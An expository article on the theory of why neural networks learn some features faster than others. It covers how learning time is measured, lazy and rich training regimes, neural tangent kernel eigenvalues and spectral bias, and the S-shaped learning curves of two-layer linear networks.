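# Why neural networks learn some features faster than others

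## What it means to learn one feature faster than another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A network may learn one pattern in the examples within a few hundred steps, another only after many thousands, and a third never, even when all three would improve its predictions. Deep learning theorists try to identify the quantities that determine these speeds.

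In an invented example, a network learns to sort pictures of squares and triangles by shape, and 90% of the squares are red while 90% of the triangles are green. After 300 steps it gets about 90% of the pictures right, but repainting a red square green flips its answer, which shows that it is using colour. It gets the green squares right only after 10,000 steps. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) observed the same order in a real experiment, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained image networks to name the colour, texture and shape of objects, with ten options for each, and the networks learned colour first and shape last. Each property had its own output, so the networks could not answer with colour instead of shape, and the delay in learning shape needs some other explanation.

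### How training proceeds

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is half the average squared error, L(θ) = ½ E[(f(x) − y)²], where θ stands for all the weights, f(x) is the network's output on input x, y is the target and E is an average over examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), points in the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate.

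Theorists usually replace the steps of gradient descent with a smooth motion, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), called gradient flow. For a small learning rate η, k steps cover a time of about t = ηk. A pattern that takes t = 5 to learn therefore takes about 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 at 0.001. The number of steps depends on the learning rate, but the ratio between two patterns' learning times stays about the same.

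Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Training that uses each example only once is called "online".

The hidden units sit between the input and the output. In the simplest network, each one takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. The weights start as random numbers, whose typical size is called the initialisation scale.

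### Measuring when a feature arrives

A feature is a function of the input that helps predict the target. Examples include colour, a frequency in a signal, a product of two coordinates, and the presence of a phrase in a sentence. Lampinen and colleagues also use this definition, under which features are properties of the data and exist before any network does. The functions that the hidden units compute are the network's *internal* features, which may or may not match the features in the data.

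To measure when a network learns a feature φ, theorists project the network's output onto it. Scale φ so that its average is zero and its mean square is one, and let c(t) = E[f(x)φ(x)] at training time t. If the target's projection onto φ is c* > 0, the learning time is the first t at which c(t) reaches a chosen fraction q of c*. Suppose the target is 2φ₁ + φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are uncorrelated features scaled this way, and the network's output starts at zero. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it starts at ½(4 + 1) = 2.5 and falls to 0.5 once the network has learned φ₁ alone. The loss has then fallen by 80% although the network has learned nothing of φ₂, so the loss curve is a poor measure of when the network learns any single feature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a similar finding in trained models, where the overall curves were smooth and abrupt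 gains in separate skills became visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example.

The choice of q can also change which feature counts as faster. Feature A might reach half its final share at step 100 but 95% of it only at step 2,000, while feature B shows no progress until step 300 and reaches 95% by step 500. A is faster at q = 0.5 and slower at q = 0.95.

A more direct test is to scramble the feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, then shuffled one property, such as colour, across the test images and left the others unchanged. The drop in accuracy measures how much the network depends on that property. They also built test sets in which only one property predicted the label.

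The remaining method is to train a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, to recover a feature from the hidden units' activity while the network's own weights stay frozen. Repeating this at saved checkpoints shows how well the feature can be recovered as training progresses. *Shape or Texture* (2021) took a related measurement at 18 checkpoints of an image network. It estimated how much of the hidden activity encoded shape and how much encoded texture, and found that the network was very sensitive to texture at the start and more sensitive to shape later.

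These methods can disagree about when a feature is learned. In the example of the squares and triangles, if shape and colour are coded as +1 or −1, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At step 300 the network's output equals colour, so its projection onto shape is already 0.8, and shape counts as learned at any threshold q up to 0.8. But scrambling the shapes doesn't change the output, which depends only on colour, so by that test shape hasn't been learned. Projection is reliable when features are uncorrelated, as most of the theory assumes.

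Scrambling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a feature the network has partly learned. Suppose the output later becomes 0.7 × colour + 0.3 × shape, and its sign decides the class. Colour still determines the class whenever the two disagree, so shuffling shapes doesn't reduce accuracy, even though shape now affects the output.

Probes are more misleading, because a feature can be readable before the network has learned anything. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read colour perfectly from the upper layers of image networks with random, untrained weights, so a probe would put colour's learning time at zero. Comparing with the untrained network can correct for this, but a probe still shows only which features are present, not which ones the output uses. The share of hidden activity a feature takes up is no more reliable. In residual image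 networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, Lampinen and colleagues found that shape came to dominate the hidden activity, although the networks still learned to name colour correctly first.

### Speed, sample need, order and final reliance

"The network learns colour more easily than shape" can mean that the network learns colour in fewer training steps, from fewer examples, or before shape, or that the trained network depends on colour. Papers switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

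A feature can take SGD an enormous number of steps to learn even when a few examples are enough to identify it. Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, works through the case of parity. Each input is a list of d values of ±1, and the target is the product of the values in some unknown subset of positions. About 2d examples are enough to identify the subset by solving linear equations, but SGD needs a number of steps exponential in d, because the part of the gradient that depends on the right subset is extremely small. With d = 50, a hundred examples are enough, but the squared size of that part of the gradient is of order 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one part in 10¹⁵, up to factors that grow much more slowly with d.

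In online SGD, the number of training steps determines the number of examples used, because each step uses fresh examples. Once training reuses its data, the two are separate measurements. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a network learning to name objects by colour needed a smaller training set to reach 70% accuracy on its test than one learning to name them by shape. The main finding of Marty and colleagues is that their networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit's shape when it was large. Both results are about the number of examples needed, not the number of steps. Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each training set size, so their finding doesn't show which feature any single network learned first.

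A claim about the order in which a network learns features is weaker than a claim about how fast it learns them. As long as gradient flow is a fair approximation of training, doubling the learning rate halves the time it takes to learn each feature but doesn't change the order.

A network that learns one feature first does not necessarily rely on it more at the end of training. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a network had to report two things about a list of 32 bits: an easy feature that it could read directly from the input, and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. It learned the easy feature almost at once and the other much later, but ended with perfect test accuracy on both. So a network can still learn a slow feature when that feature has its own output. But when two features compete to predict one label, the network can favor the less predictive one. Hermann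 and Lampinen found that a network preferred an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time to a harder one that matched it 90% of the time.

### What moves during training

No single law of speed covers all networks, and the main reason is that training can work in two quite different ways.

In the lazy regime, the weights barely move. Each hidden unit still computes almost exactly what it did at random initialisation, and the network fits its targets through many tiny changes that add up at the output. In the rich regime, the weights move far, and the hidden units come to detect features of the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the lazy regime to elastic deformation, in which a small force stretches a material without changing its internal structure, and the rich regime to plastic deformation, in which a larger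 force rearranges that structure.

Changing a single constant that multiplies the network's output is enough to switch between the two regimes. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a smaller one with three, and multiplied the output by such a constant. With the constant at 0.1, the hidden units' weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With the constant at 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell. To raise the final output by 1, the output before multiplication has to change by 10 in the first case and by only 1/30 in the second. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), which named the lazy regime, demonstrated that a large initialisation scale has much the same effect as a large multiplier.

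The lazy and rich regimes are the two ends of a range. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues place a network on this range by how far its neural tangent kernel (a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the output on another) has drifted since initialisation. They also show that the balance of scale between layers matters as well as the overall scale. Both ends are relevant in practice. Small initialisations push networks towards the rich end, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model happens close to the lazy end.

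The shape of the learning curve depends on the regime. When the internal features stay fixed, the unlearned share of a feature shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time, which gives an exponential curve. At rate r, the unlearned share falls by half after 0.69/r and by 90% after 2.3/r. In the rich regime, where the internal features are themselves growing, early progress speeds up later learning and the curve is S-shaped. In the standard S-curve, the learned share u grows at the rate r·u(1 − u). Starting from 0.001, u takes 6.9/r to reach one half, and then only another 2.2/r to reach 90%. Starting from 0.00001, it takes 11.5/r to reach one half. Learning time in the rich regime therefore depends heavily on how small the weights were at the start, and most of it can pass with almost no visible progress.

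Networks can learn things in the same order in the lazy and rich regimes, even though they learn at different speeds. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained the same image network in both regimes from the same starting weights. The lazy version needed 320,000 steps and the rich version 64,000, so they compared the two at points where their average training loss was equal. Both versions learned easy pictures before hard ones, but the gap was wider in the rich version. Easy pictures are those that networks tend to classify correctly without having trained on them. Because the study compared pictures rather than features, it is only indirect evidence about features. Its method of comparing at equal progress can be applied to features directly.

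### The trouble with "simple features first"

Neural networks are often said to have a simplicity bias, meaning that they learn simple features first. This explains why they learn some features faster only if "simple" is defined without reference to speed. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, call their odd-or-even feature harder partly because it needs a larger network and partly because it takes more updates to learn. The second reason is circular, because the number of updates is what the simplicity bias is supposed to explain.

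Some definitions of simplicity don't depend on what networks learn first. Theodosis describes an experiment in which "simple" means linear. Early in training, a linear classifier could account for all of the network's performance, and the two diverged only near the point where the linear classifier could improve no further. The definition didn't guarantee this result, so it is a finding. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured simplicity by the number of parameters in the smallest network of a given design that could fit a feature: about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. The ranking broadly matched which features the trained networks relied on, but the study didn't compare it with how fast they learned each one. The measure also depends partly on training, since a network big enough to represent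 a feature may still fail to learn it.

Marty and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly define a simple model as one that a network learns from few examples. On its own, this definition would be circular, but it is useful if measurements from one setting predict what a network learns in another. The researchers measure how hard each feature is to learn on data where only that feature is informative, then use these measurements to predict the training set size at which a network given both features will switch from one to the other. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

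The independent definitions of "simple" do not all pick out the same features. Some research defines simple features as low-frequency ones, meaning functions that vary slowly across the input. Other research defines them by low-order statistics, so that averages come before correlations between pairs of inputs, and pairs before larger groups. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) adds another ordering, in which image networks use the strength of each spatial frequency before its phase, which determines where the light and dark bands fall. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither the frequency account nor the statistics account is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They also suggest that networks may merely favour common patterns, and that many of the common patterns in natural data are slowly varying and low-order. Training networks on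 data in which slowly varying patterns are rare and jagged ones are common would help to distinguish these accounts.

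## Kernel eigenvalues: speed when the internal features stay fixed

A lazy network's internal features stay fixed, so training it resembles linear regression, where the inputs are fixed and training adjusts only the weights. Theorists can calculate the learning speeds of linear regression exactly and apply the result to wide networks.

### The law in linear regression

Suppose a model's output is f(x) = w·x, the target is w*·x, and the inputs average zero. The gradient of half the average squared error is Σ(w − w*), where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Gradient flow then gives

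d(w − w*)/dt = −Σ(w − w*).

Every covariance matrix has special directions, called eigenvectors, which it stretches without turning. If v is an eigenvector of length one, then Σv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the inputs along v. Let e = v·(w − w*) be the error along v. The equation above becomes de/dt = −λe, and its solution is

e(t) = e(0) exp(−λt).

Each eigenvector is therefore a separate mode that the model learns at its own rate. If the weights start at zero, the model has learned a share 1 − exp(−λt) of the mode by time t, so it has learned a share q at t = ln(1/(1 − q))/λ. Reducing a mode's error to 1% of its initial value takes t = 4.6/λ, which is 0.46 for a mode with λ = 10 and 4.6 for a mode with λ = 1.

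The model learns both modes at the same time, but at different rates. At t = 0.1 it has learned 63% of the fast mode and 10% of the slow one. By the time it has learned 99% of the fast mode, it has learned 37% of the slow one.

The size of the target has no effect on these times. Doubling w* along v doubles the error the model has to remove, but it also doubles the gradient. The times depend instead on how much the inputs vary along v. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so the model learns that coordinate 10,000 times faster if it is uncorrelated with the others.

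Real training takes steps of finite size, and each step multiplies a mode's error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Training diverges if ηλ exceeds 2 for any mode, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for all of them. If two modes have λ = 10 and λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 removes the fast mode's error in a single step, while the slow mode's error shrinks by 10% per step and takes 44 steps to fall to 1%. The number of steps a mode needs therefore depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to its own.

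### From regression to wide networks

A network is not linear in its weights, but it is nearly so when the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replaced the network with its first-order approximation,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output, not of the loss, with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, though it can still depend on x in a complicated way. It amounts to linear regression with the long vector ∇f(x; θ₀), which has one entry per weight, in place of x.

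The next step is to follow the error r(x) = f(x) − y(x). Under gradient flow the weights move at the rate dθ/dt = −E[∇f(x′) r(x′)], where the average runs over the training inputs x′. The output at x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

dr(x)/dt = −E[K(x, x′) r(x′)], with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). K(x, x′) is large when the same weight changes would move the outputs at x and x′ together.

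The last step is to split the error r into modes, which are the eigenfunctions of the kernel. An eigenfunction φᵢ satisfies E[K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′)] = λᵢφᵢ(x), just as an eigenvector satisfies Σv = λv. If aᵢ is the part of the error along φᵢ, the equation for r separates into daᵢ/dt = −λᵢaᵢ, so aᵢ(t) = aᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt). The eigenfunctions are therefore the features that a lazy network learns independently, each in a time proportional to 1/λᵢ.

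All of this requires K to stay fixed. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that K stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers, if the weights are scaled in a particular way. In that limit, K depends only on the network's depth, its activation function (the nonlinear function inside each hidden unit) and the variance of its starting weights.

Width has this effect because small changes from many units add up in the output. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, scaled as Jacot and colleagues scale it, weights are typically of size 1 and move by about 1/√n during training. Each unit then changes the output by about 1/n, so all n units together change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, a typical weight moves by only 1% of its size, but the output still changes enough to fit the training data.

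Lee and colleagues measured this in networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank as 1/√n, and the change in the kernel shrank at a rate closer to 1/n. The linear approximation also tracked the outputs of much more realistic networks, including a wide residual network.

### Why smooth functions have large eigenvalues

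Suppose there are two similar training inputs, and the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. Dividing the kernel matrix by 2, to average over the examples, gives the eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.95, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.05. If both targets are +1, correcting the prediction for one input also helps correct the other, and the error falls to 1% of its initial value by t = 4.8. If the targets are +1 and −1, each correction mostly undoes the other, and the error doesn't reach 1% until t = 92. A smooth function gives similar inputs similar targets, so it corresponds to the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue.

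In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) worked out the eigenvalues for a network with one hidden layer and data spread evenly over a sphere. The eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a circle. Each has a degree k, and those of higher degree vary faster across the sphere. For inputs with d + 1 coordinates and even k, the eigenvalue is at least of order d^(1−k) when d is much larger than k, and at least of order k^(−d−1) when k is much larger than d. If the eigenvalues are close to the first bound and d = 100, a function of degree 4 takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as one of degree 2.

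The odd degrees above 1 are an exception, because their eigenvalues are exactly zero. A lazy network of this design never learns a function of degree 3, although it does learn functions of degree 4, which are less smooth. This happens because the hidden units have no bias terms, the adjustable constants that shift each unit's threshold. The eigenvalues determine the learning speed, so "smooth functions first" is only a rule of thumb.

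Cao and colleagues tested the law on a network with 4,096 hidden units, trained by plain gradient descent on 1,000 points in ten dimensions. The target was a sum of functions of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The network learned them in that order, and the error in each fell almost exponentially. The order stayed the same when they made the higher-degree components larger, as expected if a component's size doesn't affect how long it takes to learn. They also proved that, in this setting, modes with large eigenvalues, which the network learns faster, need fewer examples and a narrower network.

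### Spectral bias and the frequency principle

Before theorists had worked out these eigenvalues, two groups had independently seen networks fit low frequencies first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named this tendency "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. In one version every wave had amplitude 1. In the other the amplitude rose with frequency, from 0.1 to 1, so that fitting the highest frequency first would have reduced the loss the most. They trained for 80,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs. In both versions the network fitted the lower frequencies first.

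This result agrees with the kernel account but does not cleanly test the exponential law. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, rather than plain gradient descent. They also found that the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies, whereas in the lazy regime the weights barely change. They explain the order by this growth. A network with small weights cannot produce an output that varies quickly, so it can fit high frequencies only after its weights have grown. The experiment is better evidence that the order holds outside the lazy regime than that a fixed kernel causes it.

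Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported the same order in *Frequency Principle*. In their simplest experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units learned sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x from 201 points. It fitted sin x very quickly, sin 3x much more slowly and sin 5x last.

Here, frequency means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not the spatial frequency of an image, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A picture full of fine stripes has high spatial frequencies, but a classifier that gives all similar pictures the same label is still a low-frequency function.

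Measuring output frequencies directly is impractical for images, because the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Xu and colleagues used two indirect methods on standard sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. In the first, they measured frequencies only along the direction in input space in which the images vary most. In the second, they averaged the labels of nearby images, then treated the smoothed labels as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. With both methods, the error in the low-frequency part fell faster. The second method gave this result even for VGG16, a deep image network.

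Rahaman and colleagues also used images of digits, but added a wave to the correct labels. Low-frequency waves hurt the network's best performance on held-out images. With high-frequency waves, the network fitted the true labels first, by about step 200 in one experiment, and began to fit the wave only later, so its best performance hardly suffered.

Xu and colleagues solved a simple differential equation with both a network and the Jacobi method, a standard numerical procedure that repeatedly corrects each point from its neighbours. Unlike the network, the Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first. The researchers got a good solution sooner by training the network for a while and then using its output as the starting point for the Jacobi method.

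To explain why networks learn low frequencies first, they analysed a single hidden layer of tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped output. When the weights are small, each unit varies slowly across the input, and low-frequency errors almost always produce a larger gradient than high-frequency ones. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended the argument to deeper networks by linking the smoothness of the network's function to how fast the loss decays with frequency. These arguments do not need a fixed kernel, but they show only which frequencies are learned faster, not how long each takes.

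### Uneven data

Most training data is clustered rather than evenly spread. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) solves the kernel for points on a circle whose density p is constant within each arc but may differ between arcs. On an arc with density p, the time to learn a wave of frequency κ grows as κ²/p. At equal density, a wave of frequency 30 takes about nine times as long as one of frequency 10.

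They checked the formula by training a network on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. Learning time rose as the square of the frequency in each region, and the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. The formula fit less well on an ordinary sphere, where regions with two, three and four times the density learned only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. The researchers attributed this to the experiment's sensitivity to how the points were sampled.

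A network can learn a high frequency before a low one if the high frequency is in a region where the data is denser. By the formula, a wave of frequency 6 on an arc with density 4 takes 36/4 = 9 units of time, while a wave of frequency 4 on an arc with density 1 takes 16. This is a problem for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the network fits the noise in its data. In one of Basri and colleagues' examples, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the low-frequency part of the target in the sparse region. By then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region, which could be noise in a real dataset.

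They also compared shallow networks with deep ones. Learning time grew at the same rate at high frequencies regardless of depth, but depth weakened the bias at low frequencies. Deep networks learned frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

The exact solution covers only densities that are constant in patches. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that researchers still observe the bias on clustered real data, where this theory does not apply. Cao and colleagues ran small experiments on three uneven distributions, including a mixture of three clusters. Their network still learned the lower degrees faster, although spherical harmonics were no longer the exact eigenfunctions.

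The shape of the data, like its density, affects how fast a network learns each frequency. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 points along a closed curve in the plane and trained a network to learn a sum of waves that ran along the curve, with 20 to 200 cycles per circuit. When the curve was a circle, the network showed the usual bias toward low frequencies. When the curve was a flower with many petals, the network learned the high frequencies much more easily. The relevant frequency is how rapidly the wave changes across the input space, which here is the plane. The petals make the curve longer, so a wave with the same number of cycles per circuit changes more slowly across the plane.

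### Changing the activation function or the inputs

If the eigenvalues cause the bias, changing them should change the order in which the network learns features. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) changes the eigenvalues by replacing the activation function. It compares ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, with a "Hat" function, which rises from zero to a peak, falls back to zero and stays there.

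Their theory uses a network with one input and n hidden units. Only the output weights train, so the internal features stay fixed and the regression law holds exactly. With ReLU, the largest eigenvalue exceeds the j-th smallest by a factor of about (n/j)⁴. With 100 units, the tenth-smallest eigenvalue is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest, and its mode needs about 46,000 steps to reach 99%. These slow modes are rapidly oscillating functions. With a Hat function narrow enough to match the spacing of the units, the ratio of eigenvalues stays bounded however many units there are. The two differ because a ReLU unit affects the output everywhere beyond its threshold, so many units have nearly the same effect, whereas a narrow Hat unit affects only a small interval.

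In their experiments, ReLU and tanh networks learned sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x from low frequency to high, while the Hat network favored neither low nor high frequencies. However, the Hat network's starting weights were also eight times as large, and larger weights make each unit vary faster across the input. In a second experiment, both networks had standard starting weights, but the researchers multiplied the Hat function's input by 100, which has a similar effect. The results fit the eigenvalue account, but they don't separate the effect of the activation function's shape from the effect of how narrow a range of inputs each unit responds to.

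The other approach changes the inputs. With Fourier features, the network receives cos(bx) and sin(bx), for many randomly chosen values of b, instead of the input x. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, analysed the smallest case, with one value of b, inputs between 0 and 1, and a single layer of trainable weights. The kernel is K(x, x′) = cos(b(x − x′)), and its only nonzero eigenvalues are (1 + sin(b)/b)/2 and (1 − sin(b)/b)/2.

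With b = 1 the eigenvalues are 0.92 and 0.08. The first belongs to a nearly constant function and the second to a nearly straight slope, so the model learns the flatter function about 12 times faster. With b = 20 the eigenvalues are 0.52 and 0.48, and both eigenfunctions are waves with about three cycles between 0 and 1. The model learns both at almost the same speed, but it can hardly learn a constant, because a constant barely overlaps with either wave. This encoding therefore reverses the usual order, in which the model learns a constant before fast waves. Practical encodings avoid such extremes by mixing many values of b, but their designers still have to choose a range that suits the target.

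Wang and colleagues turned to these encodings because ordinary networks can fail badly on problems with two scales. They trained one to solve a differential equation whose solution is sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(50πx), and it had not found the solution after ten million steps. The network could represent this function, and they note that learning it directly from enough samples is not difficult. But here the loss measured how well the output satisfied the equation inside the interval, and the training data included the solution's values only at the two endpoints.

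### How the account stands now

Some researchers now treat spectral bias as established and use it as a tool. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to find functions that describe correlations in certain physical theories. The networks had to satisfy a symmetry equation, match the function's known behaviour near one end and pass through one known value. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, yet in many cases the networks came within a few percent of the physically correct one. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the networks' preference for smooth functions. In support, they found that smooth activation functions worked better than ReLU, and that polynomials with a penalty on fast variation also fit well in a few examples. But they did not measure the order in which the networks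 learned different frequencies, so their results are evidence about which function the networks end up learning rather than about speed.

Spectral bias might also explain why deep learning works so well on new data, although *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a hypothesis. The evidence is mostly that networks generalise better on tasks dominated by low frequencies. Xu and colleagues found that low frequencies dominate the labels of their image datasets, on which networks generalise well. They also trained a network on 200 examples of a ten-coordinate parity problem, which consists of high frequencies, and it generalised badly. Both results fit the hypothesis, but images and parity differ in many other ways.

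### What a fixed kernel cannot describe

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the lazy regime. In that regime, the eigenvalues depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the distribution of inputs, but not on the targets.

Suppose the inputs have 101 coordinates and the target is a function of degree 4 that depends on only one of them. When the inputs cover the sphere evenly, every function of degree 4 has the same eigenvalue, so a lazy network learns this target no faster than a degree-4 function of all 101 coordinates. A network in the rich regime can turn its hidden units towards the relevant coordinate, much as the hidden units in Simon and colleagues' experiment clustered around the three useful directions. This changes the kernel during training, so the initial eigenvalues no longer determine the learning time.

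A fixed kernel also restricts the shape of the loss curve. Under gradient flow, the training loss is the sum of terms ½aᵢ(0)² exp(−2λᵢt). Each term falls fastest at the start and then flattens, so their sum does too. If a network's loss under gradient flow stays level and then drops sharply, its kernel must have changed.

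## Correlation strength: speed when all layers learn together

The simplest network whose kernel changes during training is a linear network with two layers of weights and no activation function. Its output is f(x) = W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ connects the input to the hidden units and W₂ connects the hidden units to the output. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training the two-layer network is more complicated than linear regression because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) and found that the network learns a mode faster when that mode links inputs to targets more strongly.

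### Splitting the task into modes

The derivation assumes whitened inputs, meaning that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. All the network can then learn about the task is in the matrix C = E[yxᵀ], which holds the correlation between each target value and each input coordinate. Gradient flow on half the average squared error gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁), τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

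The constant τ sets the unit of time. It is 1 for gradient flow as defined earlier, and 1/η if t counts steps at learning rate η.

Like any matrix, C has a singular value decomposition, C = Σₖ sₖqₖvₖᵀ. The input patterns vₖ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the output patterns qₖ. Each term in the sum is called a mode. When the input contains vₖ, the target tends to contain qₖ, and the singular value sₖ, called the correlation strength, measures how strong this tendency is.

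In an example modelled on one in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, a network learns to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each of which has its own input unit. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. If C is a sum over the four items instead of an average, which changes only the unit of time, its singular values are √7 ≈ 2.65, √3 ≈ 1.73, 1 and 1. The strongest mode represents what the four items share, and the next separates animals from plants. The two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

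Now suppose that the starting weights line up with the modes. Each input pattern then drives its own direction in the hidden layer with some weight a, and that direction drives the matching output pattern with some weight b. The modes don't affect each other, and each one follows two equations:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. The product rule gives

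τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

In a lazy network, the error in a mode shrinks at a rate equal to the kernel's eigenvalue. Here a² + b² takes the eigenvalue's place, but it grows as the weights grow. If the two layers start equal, then a² + b² = 2u, and the equation becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

### The S-shaped curve

Integrating this equation from a starting value u₀ gives the time at which the network reaches any later value u:

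t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

Solved for u, it gives the whole learning curve:

u(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Growth slows as u approaches s because the remaining error shrinks. If u starts at a small value ε, it comes within ε of s after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The learning time is therefore of order τ/s, times a logarithm that depends on the size of the starting weights.

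This example uses τ = 1, u₀ = 0.001, a strong mode with s = 4 and a weak mode with s = 1. The table compares the two-layer network with a one-layer model that starts at zero and learns the same task.

| Share learned | Two layers, s = 4 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 | 2.30 |

At t = 1.31, the two-layer network has learned 90% of the strong mode but only 1.4% of the weak one. It reaches 10% of the weak mode at t = 2.35.

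The one-layer model follows the exponential law of linear regression. Whitening makes all input variances equal, so every mode has the same eigenvalue and the same learning time, whatever its correlation strength. Even with unequal eigenvalues, the model would make progress on every mode from the start. The long delay before a weak mode starts to grow comes from having two layers with small weights.

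Smaller starting weights lengthen this delay but not the rise that follows, and they move the modes further apart in time. With u₀ = 0.000001, the half-way times become 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap between them grows from 2.4 to 5.0. As the starting weights approach zero, the rise takes up a negligible part of the learning time, so learning looks like a sudden jump.

A larger start has the opposite effect. With u₀ = 0.1, the weak mode reaches its half-way point at t = 1.10 instead of 3.45. Saxe and colleagues used this to explain the then-common technique of first training a network to reproduce its inputs and then training it on the real task. The first stage can leave the modes with strengths near one. The technique works only if the directions in which the inputs vary most match the input patterns of the task. Handwritten digits roughly meet this condition, and a five-layer linear network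 trained this way learned them sooner than one that started with small random weights, even including the time taken by the first stage.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In the example of the four living things, with u₀ = 0.001, the network is halfway to learning what all four share at t = 1.49, halfway to separating animals from plants at t = 2.15, and halfway to learning the finer distinctions at t = 3.45. Saxe et al. (2018) found the same order for larger datasets generated from a branching tree, in which properties pass down the branches and occasionally change. Broader distinctions in the tree have larger singular values.

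Learning modes at different times produces temporary mistakes about individual facts. A salmon can't fly, so the correct output for flying is 0. After training, the network's output is the sum of +0.25 from what all four items share, +0.25 from the mode that separates animals from plants, and −0.5 from the mode that separates the canary from the salmon. The network learns the negative contribution last, so its output rises to about 0.38 at t = 2.6 and then falls back towards 0. Progress on one output is therefore a poor measure of progress on any one feature. In a one-layer model that starts at zero, the three contributions grow in proportion and always cancel. Saxe and colleagues proved that a one-layer model never makes this kind of error.

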